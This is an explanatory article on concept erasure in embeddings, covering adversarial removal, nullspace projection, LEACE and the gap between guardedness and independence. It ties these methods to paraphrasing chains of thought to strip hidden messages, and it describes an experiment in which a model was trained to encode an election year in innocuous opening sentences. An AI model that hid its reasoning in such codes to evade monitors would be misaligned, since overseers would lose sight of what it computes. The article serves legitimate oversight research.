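# Does removing a signal remove it? What concept erasure in embeddings implies for paraphrasing hidden reasoning

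## What does it mean for a signal to be gone?

Concept erasure is a set of machine learning techniques for removing one chosen piece of information, such as a person's gender, from the numbers a model computes about a text or image, while leaving the rest in place. Researchers use it to make systems fairer, protect privacy, and study what models rely on. In AI safety, paraphrasing has a similar aim. A second language model rewrites a first model's reasoning to keep the meaning but remove any message hidden in the wording. Both techniques have to remove a signal while keeping the data useful, and their users then have to work out whether the signal is really gone.

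### Embeddings and concept erasure

A language model represents a word, sentence or document as an embedding, a vector that often has several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. A company that screens job applicants can embed each CV and train a small model to turn the embedding into a score. The embedding usually contains far more information than the score requires, including information about protected attributes, which a system should not use. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine, including age, disability, race and sex.

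To find out whether embeddings carry an attribute, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts the attribute from the embedding. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, while a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can also use interactions between them. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, embedded 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy and trained a linear probe to predict the applicants' gender. Given a random man and woman from the pool, the probe ranked the pair correctly 99.6% of the time.

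Deleting the obvious clues from the text beforehand helps, but only up to a point. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, compared nine embedding models on 24,000 synthetic CVs, split evenly between men and women. From the original biographies a nonlinear probe got the gender right in 97% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the embedding model. After the removal of names, pronouns and titles it was still right in 74.5% to 80.2%, where a coin toss would manage 50%. (The probe also saw structured details such as education and languages, so the biographies may not account for all of the remainder.)

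Concept erasure changes the embedding instead of the text. An eraser takes an embedding X and returns a changed one, Z, from which nobody should be able to predict the attribute C. An adversary is anyone who tries to recover C anyway, and leakage is how much better the adversary does than a guess made without the data. In the CV experiment, leakage after scrubbing was 24.5 to 30.2 percentage points of accuracy.

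### Chains of thought and paraphrasing

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To work out how long a journey takes, for instance, a model may first write down the distance, then the speed, then the division. These steps often improve the answer, and overseers can read them. But Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a visible trace need not reflect the computation inside the model or make the model's behaviour easier to monitor. Hidden reasoning is a narrower concern, in which the text does contain steps that the model uses, but in a form that its overseers cannot read.

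In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political answers that matched the user's own views. The user's biography did not state those views. It gave a birth year and said whether the user had liked the president elected when they were a certain age, so the model had to work out the election year first. Models trained to answer at once could not do this. Roger and Greenblatt then assigned a harmless opening sentence to each of the 18 possible election years, such as "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" for 1972. A model trained on this code matched the user's views more often than one that answered directly, although its text never mentioned an election. Randomly chosen openings brought no such gain, so the extra words alone did not cause the improvement. The code was not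 easy to learn, and in two of six training runs the model failed to use it accurately.

This kind of code is vulnerable to a paraphraser, the model that does the rewriting, because all 18 openings mean much the same and can be merged without losing that meaning. If the paraphraser turns every opening into "I will think about this first", the text no longer encodes the year. But if it gives each opening its own characteristic rewording, a search for the original 18 sentences will find none of them, yet anyone who has collected enough rewritten examples can still work out which year each one stands for.

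### Independence and guardedness

"Removed" can mean two different things. The stricter standard is independence, which means that Z contains no information about C. This is written I(Z;C) = 0, where I is mutual information, defined in Claude Shannon's theory of communication as the average number of bits by which seeing Z reduces uncertainty about C. For an attribute with two equally common values, the uncertainty starts at one bit, so the mutual information lies between zero and one. At zero, no predictor can use Z to do better than guessing. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, state the goal of concept erasure as protection against all adversaries, which requires independence.

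Guardedness is a weaker condition than independence. It requires only that no predictor in a stated class V, such as all linear probes, predict C better than a constant guess that ignores Z. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, formalised the idea because zero mutual information was a stronger condition than they needed for methods that deal with linear predictors. Independence implies guardedness against every class, but if Z is guarded only against one class, a predictor from a larger class may still recover C.

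Much of the literature on erasure falls between the two. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) describe the choice practitioners have faced. Linear methods can come with proofs, but the proofs cover only linear probes. Nonlinear methods do better in tests against stronger probes but offer limited guarantees, so it is uncertain whether the attribute is gone or just harder to recover. Their own method aims at independence, and they prove what follows if training achieves it, though ordinary training on a finite sample may not.

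### Usable information

Both standards fit on a single scale, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced. They measure the information that a given class of predictors can exploit, as opposed to all the information present:

I_V(Z→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|Z)

Each term on the right is a penalty. A predictor assigns a probability to each possible value of C, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true value. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is zero if that probability was 100%, one bit if it was 50% and two bits if it was 25%. H_V(C) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can reach without seeing Z, and H_V(C|Z) is the lowest it can reach when it sees Z. The difference, I_V(Z→C), is the usable information, which is the number of bits by which seeing Z reduces the lowest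 average penalty.

Xu and colleagues impose one condition on V, which they call optional ignorance. Any prediction the class can make without Z must remain available when Z is present. A predictor can therefore always ignore Z, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, and guardedness against V is equivalent to independence. If V is smaller but can still make the best constant guess, usable information is a lower bound on mutual information, as Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) point out in *LEACE*. Adding predictors to such a class can raise usable information but never lower it.

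A practical reason to accept the weaker measure is that it is easier to estimate. Mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors, but Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the error in estimating usable information from a sample, provided that V is not too complex. An auditor can therefore measure how much a linear probe can extract, but usually not the most that any predictor could extract.

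Encryption can preserve all of a text's Shannon information about a label while removing almost all of its usable information. Xu and colleagues compare a text with its encrypted version under RSA, a public-key cipher. Anyone with unlimited computing power can calculate either version from the other, so both hold the same Shannon information about any label, such as the text's topic. The same is true of any fixed rule that never turns two different originals into the same result, because the result then determines the original. Yet for a class V of ordinary language-processing programs, the encrypted text has close to zero usable information about the topic. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a related example. The output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks like pure chance to any observer with realistic computing power who lacks the secret starting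 value, but an observer who has that value can reproduce the output exactly.

### A signal that one probe misses and another reads

Such a split can occur without a cipher. Suppose a cleaned embedding has just two coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random, and the attribute is whether their signs match. The four possible points are equally likely.

| First coordinate | Second coordinate | Do the signs agree? | Logistic regression's probability of "yes" |
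|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | 50% |
| −1 | −1 | yes | 50% |
| +1 | −1 | no | 50% |
| −1 | +1 | no | 50% |

Logistic regression, a standard linear probe, multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. Say that it uses equal positive weights and gives the point (+1, +1) a 75% probability of "yes". The point (−1, −1) has the opposite sum and so gets 25%, although the right answer there is "yes" as well. The first prediction costs 0.42 bits and the second costs 2, an average of 1.21, when 50% for both would have cost 1. Other weights run into the same trouble on one pair of opposite points or the other. The best available fit sets both weights to zero and returns 50% everywhere. (The average position of the "yes" points is (0, 0), and so is that of the "no" points; Belrose and colleagues proved that equal averages always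 leave linear predictors no better than a constant.)

For linear probes, then, H_V(C) and H_V(C|Z) are both one bit, so the usable information is zero. But the first three columns of the table form a four-line lookup table that gives the correct answer for every pair of coordinates. Its average penalty is zero, so the usable information is one bit for any class of predictors that includes this lookup table. An auditor who had tried only logistic regression would have wrongly concluded that the attribute had been removed from the dataset.

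Even for linear rules, whether a signal is gone depends on how answers are scored. A rule that answers "yes" only when the two coordinates add up to more than 1 is linear, and it is right on three points out of four, while a constant answer is right on two. The earlier result doesn't rule this out, because accuracy counts right answers and ignores how confident the wrong ones were. Ravfogel and colleagues, who use a very similar picture of four clusters, warn that guardedness measured by the logarithmic penalty does not imply guardedness measured by accuracy, and define the two separately.

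Testing an eraser on the data used to fit it can also mislead. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that once a linear eraser has equalised the group averages in a dataset, a logistic probe fitted to its optimum on the same data must return a constant score. The probe's chance-level result follows from how the eraser was fitted, so it is not evidence about new data or nonlinear predictors.

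### What processing can and cannot do

If someone computes Z from X without consulting C again, Z cannot contain more information about C than X did (I(Z;C) ≤ I(X;C)). This basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, applies to every method of removal, but it does not guarantee that processing removes any information about C. A reversible change removes none. An eraser may therefore change every number in an embedding, or a paraphraser every word in a text, without removing any of the signal it was meant to destroy.

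The theorem also explains why independence is worth wanting. Once I(Z;C) is zero, no later computation on Z alone can recover C. Guardedness does not guarantee this, because usable information does not obey the inequality, and computation can increase it. Decryption does so, as Xu and colleagues stress. In the example of the signs, multiplying the two coordinates is enough. The product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they do not, so a linear probe that could not recover C from the coordinates can recover it from their product.

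What an adversary can recover depends as much on their data as on their methods. If a sender scrambles a message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused, the scrambled text is independent of the message. An adversary who has only that text can't recover the message even with unlimited computing power, but one who also has the key can read all of it. In a less extreme case, He and colleagues used a linear eraser to remove the signs of a chest tube from embeddings of chest X-rays that hospitals might share for diagnosing a collapsed lung. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe could still detect who had a tube, so a recipient who knows the diagnoses may learn something that a test on the embeddings alone would miss.

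A hidden message in reasoning text is useful only if the model that depends on it can read what the overseer cannot. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines hidden content by the "steganographic gap", which is how much more a text helps a model that may know the code than it helps a comparable trusted model that does not. Anyone who claims that a signal is gone, whether from an embedding or from a chain of thought, also needs to say which reader can no longer use it.

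## What did scrubbing leave behind in the first experiments?

Many of the researchers who first tried to remove protected attributes from neural networks for text trained a small classifier alongside the network. The classifier learned to predict the attribute from the network's embeddings, and the researchers adjusted the network to make it fail. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* that the attribute could remain in the embeddings even when this classifier did no better than chance. They trained a new classifier on the embeddings afterwards, and it predicted race, gender and age better than chance.

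### The gradient-reversal layer

Researchers call this method adversarial training. Elazar and Goldberg's version comes from image recognition. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted a classifier trained on one source of pictures, such as computer-generated ones, to work on another, such as photographs. So they needed embeddings that did not show which source a picture came from. Elazar and Goldberg applied this method to tweets, with race, gender or age in place of the source.

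The system has three parts. An encoder turns a tweet into an embedding. A task classifier uses the embedding to predict something useful, such as whether the tweet is positive or negative. An adversary, which is also a classifier, uses the same embedding to predict the protected attribute. After each batch of tweets, the training program computes a loss for each classifier, which is high when its predictions are poor. The program then calculates how a small change to each weight in the system would alter these losses, and adjusts each classifier's weights to lower its own loss.

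The encoder's weights affect both losses, and this is where the gradient-reversal layer matters. It sits between the encoder and the adversary. An embedding passes forward through the layer unchanged. When the correction from the adversary's loss passes back towards the encoder, the layer multiplies it by −λ, where λ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. Suppose that raising one encoder weight would make race easier to predict. Ordinary training would raise that weight to help the adversary, but with the sign changed, training lowers it. The full update for the encoder's weights θ is

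θ ← θ − μ(∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ)

where μ is the size of the step and L_task and L_adv are the two losses. Training therefore rewards the encoder when the task classifier does better and when the adversary does worse.

According to Ganin and Lempitsky, the adversary's loss measures the difference between the two groups' embeddings only if the adversary is trained as well as possible. A poorly trained adversary fails even when the embeddings differ.

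### What a new attacker found

Elazar and Goldberg used two collections of tweets. The larger had 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing. Its race labels came from an earlier model that used each writer's location and words, with African American English and Standard American English as proxies for Black and white writers. The other had 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets by users whose gender and age group (18 to 34, or 35 and over) annotators had worked out from LinkedIn profiles. The encoders learned to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it had mentioned another user. The researchers derived the sentiment labels from emojis, then deleted the emojis for the sentiment task and the mentions for the mention task. Each dataset was split 50/50 on both the task and the attribute, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

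During adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, which they called the attacker, on its embeddings. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets.

| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after it | Task accuracy, without and with it |
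|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

In the sentiment and race case, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, while the attacker reached 56.0%. Adversarial training cut leakage, measured in points above 50%, by almost three-fifths in that case but by only about a sixth for gender. The attacker's task was hard because it had to learn from the same tweets used in adversarial training. On 166,000 tweets not used in that training, the attacker's accuracy for sentiment and race was higher, at 59.7%.

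The signal survived even in the tweets used to train the encoder and adversary, so overfitting alone doesn't explain the failure. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%, where accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%. They also found that tweets whose race label at least nine of ten attackers got right contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly. This suggests that training had too few examples of such words to weaken their link with one group.

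Elazar and Goldberg then strengthened the adversary. They enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, tried values of λ from 0.5 to 5, and trained several adversaries at once. The table gives the remaining leakage, in percentage points from 50%, for the best setting of each of these changes.

| | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mentions) | Age (mentions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
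| Standard adversary | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Best larger adversary | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Best other value of λ | 6.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Best group of adversaries | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

These figures make the remedies look better than they are, because each is the lowest of three to five attempts. No setting worked well in every case. The adversary with 8,000 units was the best of the larger ones for gender, but for age it left 9.8 points of leakage, slightly more than with no adversary. Stronger adversarial training also damaged the main task. With λ at 5, the sentiment classifier did no better than chance, and with ten adversaries, the model could not learn the main task.

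Real data is rarely balanced, so the experiments also used a dataset built so that sentiment and race were correlated. Leakage without an adversary rose to 23.5 points. A standard adversary reduced it to 10.6 and a group of five adversaries to 8.6, but every larger adversary left more leakage than the standard one.

### Why a fresh attacker wins

The attacker was no more powerful than the adversary. The embeddings were therefore not guarded even against the adversary's own class of predictors, let alone independent of the attribute. Unlike the adversary, which had to learn from embeddings that kept changing, the attacker could train on a fixed set.

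In a simplified case, one coordinate of the embedding is positive for group A and negative for group B, and the adversary learns this rule. The reversed correction then pushes the encoder to swap the signs, which makes the adversary's answers wrong. The adversary learns the new rule, and the signs swap again. Over all of training, the adversary is right about half the time, although the coordinate separates the two groups almost throughout. When the researchers freeze the encoder, the signs stop changing and a new classifier can learn the current rule. Real encoders may not behave this neatly, but the reversed correction only works against the adversary's current rule.

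Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, explain the failure in terms of mutual information. The adversary's average penalty gives only a lower bound on the information that remains, because a better predictor might extract more. For a balanced binary attribute, an average penalty of one bit gives a bound of zero, which holds for any embedding. Adversarial training lowers this bound but sets no upper limit on the information that remains.

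Training can also get stuck before it reaches a good solution. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) built an artificial dataset of points on a plane, with one group mostly above the horizontal axis and the other mostly below. One perfect solution was to reverse the signs of both coordinates for one group, which would lay it on top of the other and still leave the task easy. In 100 runs from different random starting points, adversarial training rarely produced embeddings that hid which group a point belonged to.

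Other teams found the same gap between the adversary used in training and one trained later. Moyer and colleagues reimplemented an adversarial method published by Xie and colleagues in 2017 and ran it on US census records. The adversary trained alongside the encoder predicted gender badly, but one trained afterwards was right 88.8% of the time. Always guessing the more common gender would have been right 67.5% of the time. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the much lower figure in the original paper, and acknowledged that they might have accidentally built a stronger adversary. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, point out that Xie and colleagues had tested their embeddings with logistic regression, a weaker model than the adversary they had trained against.

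Song and Shmatikov's own attacker had the same architecture as the training adversary, and adversarial training hindered it much more on some data than on others. From embeddings meant for predicting a Twitter user's age, it identified the author among 151 users 38.5% of the time before adversarial training and 34.3% after, while accuracy at predicting age fell from 76.2% to 58.0%. On photographs of places, adversarial training reduced the attacker's accuracy at naming the type of scene from 31.0% to 12.6% and barely affected performance on the main task. Training another network to make the cleaned embeddings more like uncleaned ones brought the attacker's accuracy back up to 19.7%.

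### Do the attackers work on new data?

An attacker can beat chance by learning quirks of one dataset. A word like "bling" might mark one age group in reviews of accessories and a different one in reviews of films. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this had happened in the 2018 experiments on gender and age.

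They first tested the attackers on held-out tweets from the same collection, by authors absent from the training data. After adversarial training, the attackers still did slightly better than chance, at 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. They then tried the same attackers on text from other sources, including other tweets, blogs and hotel reviews. Accuracy for gender ranged from 48.3% to 52.6%. For age it was close to 50% on reviews and social media posts but reached 55.1% on blogs. When the encoder had been trained without an adversary, the attackers did no better on new text, scoring between 50.3% and 51.6%. The leakage that adversarial training was supposed to remove was therefore largely specific to one collection of tweets.

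This considerably weakens the gender and age results as evidence about bias. They do not show that the encoders had picked up general signs of gender or age that would affect decisions about new users. Showing that would require tests on new people and new sources.

There is still reason not to trust the training adversary, however. It had the same tweets to learn from as the attacker, and the attacker found patterns in them that it had missed. Whether those patterns hold elsewhere is a separate question, and Barrett and colleagues themselves call their findings "orthogonal" to the 2018 paper's main point. They also did not retest race, where the attacker had done better on unseen tweets than on the original test set, although the unseen tweets came from the same collection and their labels depended partly on the words in them. Finally, the attackers they tested had learned only from Twitter.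 An attacker with labelled blogs could train on those directly and might do better.

*Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR* (Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues, 2019), a study of speech recognition, avoided the problem by testing on people whom the adversary had never encountered. The researchers first used adversarial training to hide the identity of 251 speakers. Accuracy at naming the speaker fell from 46.3% to 2.5%, even after the adversary had some further training on the frozen encoder. They then tested how well an attacker could confirm that a recording came from a particular person, using 29 other speakers. The equal error rate, at which the attacker wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often, was 23.1% before adversarial training and 19.6% after it, so these speakers had become slightly easier to recognise. The researchers suggest that the adversary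 may have had too few speakers to learn from, or that training to name known speakers does not carry over to verifying unknown ones.

### Debiased word vectors

Removal could also look complete when no adversary was involved. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues had proposed a measure of gender bias for word vectors, the embeddings of single words:

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

Here w, he and she are word vectors scaled to length one, and the dot means multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. The score is positive for a word whose vector is closer to "he" than to "she", and negative if it is closer to "she". Bolukbasi and colleagues then subtracted the gender direction from every word that is not gendered by definition, so "nurse" lost it but "mother" did not. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues instead trained new vectors that concentrated gender in the last coordinate,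 which users could then drop. Both methods greatly reduced bias by this measure.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the old bias could still be recovered by other means. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, according to the original vectors, and used a standard algorithm to sort the debiased vectors into two clusters without using the bias labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of words under the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues and 85.6% under that of Zhao and colleagues, compared with 99.9% and 100% for ordinary vectors. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly classified 88.9% and 96.5% of them, compared with 98.3% and 98.7% for ordinary vectors.

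The arithmetic of subtraction explains much of this. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60, and each has a component of −0.2 along the gender direction. Removing that component subtracts only (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04 from the similarity, which becomes 0.58 once both vectors are scaled back to length one. The two words are no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but they are still close to each other and to the words for other jobs that people associate with women. Gonen and Goldberg found this pattern across a list of professions. They counted the male-biased words among each profession's nearest neighbours and found that this count still correlated with the profession's original bias. The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.61 under the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, and from 0.82 to 0.79 under that of Zhao and colleagues.

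Their clustering and classifier tests used the most biased words in the vocabulary, so the accuracies would probably be lower for ordinary words. They also did not test whether a hiring system built on these vectors would treat women worse. They argue that it easily could, because a classifier that learns to prefer some male-associated words can extend the preference to other such words without using "he" or "she".

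In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) found adversarial training too unstable to use, and they say later methods handle leaked attributes more effectively. One such method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes the directions it relies on.

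## Why can a nonlinear probe recover what linear erasure removed?

Linear erasure makes the average embedding the same for every group. A linear probe can lower its average loss only if those averages differ, so it fails after erasure. But the groups may still differ in how widely their embeddings spread, how the coordinates vary together, or the shape of their distributions, and a nonlinear probe can learn from any of these differences.

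### Iterative nullspace projection

The gender direction that Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted from word vectors came from word pairs that people had picked, such as "he" and "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, trained classifiers to find the directions instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, starts by training a linear classifier to predict the attribute. It then deletes from every embedding x the component that this classifier relies on. If the attribute has two values and w is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length one, the new embedding is

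x′ = x − (w · x)w

Take w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). Then w · x is 2, and x′ is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The weighted sum for x′ is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. It is zero for every other projected embedding too, so the classifier can no longer tell any of them apart. (The nullspace is the set of vectors for which the sum is zero.)

Shrinking the component would not be enough, because a new probe can compensate with larger weights. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tests edits that shrink some directions without deleting them. Across three language models and seven targets, new linear probes averaged 89.3% balanced accuracy both before and after the edit.

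Projecting out one classifier's direction is rarely enough, because other directions also help predict the attribute. The method therefore trains a second classifier on the projected embeddings, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing. For a two-valued attribute, each round removes one dimension from the embeddings.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues tried this on the vectors of 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. At first, a linear classifier could tell the male-biased words from the female-biased ones perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds, whereas removing ten directions based on hand-picked word pairs reduced it only to 80.7%. After 35 rounds, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer was still right 85.0% of the time.

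The researchers expected this, because they had designed the method only against linear classifiers. More surprisingly, the type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) similarly found that protection against one kind of nonlinear adversary did not carry over to others.

### A single projection

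Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that all these rounds were unnecessary. They subtracted one group's average embedding from the other's and deleted only the direction of the difference. With three groups, they deleted two directions. The table compares the two methods on the same word vectors.

| | Iterative projection | Mean projection |
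|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, two groups (chance is 50%) | 50.5% after 14 rounds | 50.6% |
| Linear probe, three groups (chance is 33%) | 34.9% after 12 rounds | about 34% |
| Neural network, two groups (chance is 50%) | 85.0% after 35 rounds | 81.6% |
| Changes among the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words | 43 | 8 |

The iterative method needs so many rounds partly because of its classifier. The direction a support vector machine finds depends mainly on the words nearest the boundary between the two groups, so deleting that direction can leave the groups' averages some distance apart.

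The extra rounds seem to have improved the vectors by reducing their dimensions rather than by removing more gender information. In the 2020 experiments, the correlation between the vectors and human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues reached nearly the same correlation, 0.478 on average, by following their single projection with 34 projections along random directions.

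### The theorem

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues proved why the averages matter so much. As before, Z is the cleaned embedding and C the attribute. The theorem says that these three conditions are equivalent:

- For every convex loss, no linear predictor of C from Z has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction.
- Every group has the same mean embedding, so E[Z | C = c] = E[Z] for every value c.
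- Every coordinate of Z has zero covariance with C.

A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never greater than the average of the separate predictions' losses. The logarithmic penalty and the squared error are both convex. Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. If C has more than two values, each value gets its own 0-or-1 indicator, and the covariance with every indicator must be zero.

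To see why equal means defeat linear predictors, take any linear score b + w · Z and look at one group at a time. Convexity implies that the group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score (this is Jensen's inequality). Because the score is linear, the average score is the score of the average embedding:

average loss in group c ≥ loss at b + w · E[Z | C = c] = loss at b + w · E[Z]

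In the last step, the groups have equal means, so a linear predictor's score at the mean is the same for every group. A constant predictor could give that same score, so every linear predictor does at least as badly as some constant predictor.

The converse needs only the logarithmic penalty. With two groups, let C be 0 or 1 and let p be the share of ones. The best constant prediction gives C = 1 a probability of p. If a probe now puts a tiny weight on coordinate Z_j, its average loss changes at a rate proportional to

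E[(p − C)Z_j] = −Cov(Z_j, C)

If the covariance is nonzero, a small weight of the same sign lowers the loss, so the constant can be the best linear predictor only if the covariance is zero. Since Cov(Z_j, C) = p(E[Z_j | C = 1] − E[Z_j]), the covariance is zero exactly when the two groups have the same mean.

### The formula

Many edits equalise the means, including replacing every embedding with zeros. Belrose and colleagues derived the one that moves the embeddings least, measured by average squared distance, among all edits that multiply by a fixed matrix and add a constant:

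Z = X − W⁺PW(X − μ)

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. μ is the average embedding, and subtracting it centres the data on zero. W is a whitening matrix, which transforms the data so that every coordinate has a variance of one and no two are correlated. P keeps only the part of the whitened embedding that lies in directions that covary with C. A two-valued attribute has just one such direction. W⁺ reverses the whitening. The result is the part of the embedding that carries the linear signal, and the formula subtracts it from X.

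Whitening makes the edit smaller, as an example from *LEACE* shows. Let X₁ and C each be +1 or −1 at random, independently of each other, and let X₂ = X₁ + C. Only X₂ covaries with C. Setting X₂ to zero removes the signal with an average squared change of 2. But because X₁ partly predicts X₂, the formula replaces X₂ with X₁ instead, which removes the signal just as fully with an average squared change of 1.

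The formula deleted 17 dimensions to remove 18 part-of-speech labels from the embeddings of BERT, a language model. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection deleted 360 dimensions, and afterward a linear probe still predicted the labels better than guessing the most common one.

### What equal averages leave behind

Suppose each embedding has a single coordinate x and belongs to one of two equally common groups. In both groups x is normally distributed with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in the narrow group and 3 in the wide one. Because the means are equal, P is zero and the LEACE formula returns every embedding unchanged. Yet large values of x, positive or negative, come mostly from the wide group.

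| Rule for answering "wide" | Narrow group, correct | Wide group, correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression at its optimum (50% for every x) | a guess | a guess | 50% |
| x is above 1.57 | 94.2% | 30.0% | 62.1% |
| x is above 1.57 or below −1.57 | 88.4% | 60.0% | 74.2% |

The two bell curves cross where x² = (9/4) ln 3, so the cut-offs are x = ±1.57. Between the cut-offs, x is more likely to come from the narrow group, and outside them it is more likely to come from the wide one. The two-sided rule is therefore the most accurate way to predict the group from this coordinate.

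Even a very small neural network can apply this rule. One hidden unit outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and another does the same for −x. Their sum is the absolute value of x, and the network guesses "wide" when that sum is above a cut-off. Logistic regression can also use the signal if x² is added as a second coordinate, because the log-odds of "wide" are (4/9)x² − ln 3, which is linear in x².

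Correlations can carry the attribute too. In the earlier example of two coordinates whose signs either match or differ, both groups have the same means and variances. But the correlation between the coordinates is +1 in one group and −1 in the other, which is enough to identify the group.

Groups can match in all these respects and still have differently shaped distributions. For example, one group's coordinate might be −1 or +1 with equal probability, while the other's is 0 with probability 3/4 and −2 or +2 with probability 1/8 each. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, but any single value identifies the group with certainty.

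For this reason, some newer methods address more than the groups' means. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) combines LEACE with a projection that removes the largest differences between the groups' covariances, then uses a nonlinear probe to find more of the signal. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) is designed to make the groups' whole distributions indistinguishable.

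### Loss is not accuracy

The rule that scored 62.1% applies one cut-off to one coordinate, so it is linear. Its score doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers convex losses and accuracy isn't a convex loss.

Suppose a logistic regression copied this rule with the score x − 1.57. It would give "wide" a probability of 81% at x = 3 but only 1% at x = −3. Members of the wide group are equally likely to be near either value. For them, the logarithmic penalty would be 0.3 bits at x = 3 and 6.6 bits at x = −3, whereas predicting 50% would give a penalty of one bit each time. Training on this penalty therefore pushes the weight back to zero, as with the matching signs, but someone who picks a cut-off for accuracy can keep the rule.

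Outliers can make the discrepancy much larger. If everyone in group A has the value 0, while 99% of group B have −1 and 1% have 99, both means are zero, so no linear probe can beat a constant on any convex loss. But a cut-off at −0.5 correctly classifies everyone in A and 99% of B. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that outliers can spoil mean projection in this way. They propose an alternative based on a multidimensional median. It guarantees that any linear rule will make at least a certain number of errors, but it takes too much computation for long vectors.

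The difference matters for fairness because decisions usually involve cut-offs. Belrose and colleagues prove that once the means are equal, every linear score has the same average in every group. But an employer who used x as a score and interviewed everyone above 1.57 would still invite 30.0% of the wide group and 5.8% of the narrow group.

Only guardedness measured by accuracy can limit such gaps. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues prove a bound that applies when two groups are equally common and no linear rule beats guessing by more than ε in predicting the group. It implies that any linear yes-or-no rule's acceptance rates for the two groups differ by at most 2ε. In the two-variance example, ε is 12.1 percentage points, and the employer's acceptance rates differ by the full 24.2 points.

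### Classifiers built on erased embeddings

People often erase an attribute from embeddings so that they can train a classifier on the result, for example to predict someone's profession from a biography. Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether that classifier's predictions could still reveal the attribute. They use the term "log-linear guardedness" to mean that models such as logistic regression cannot predict the attribute from the embeddings.

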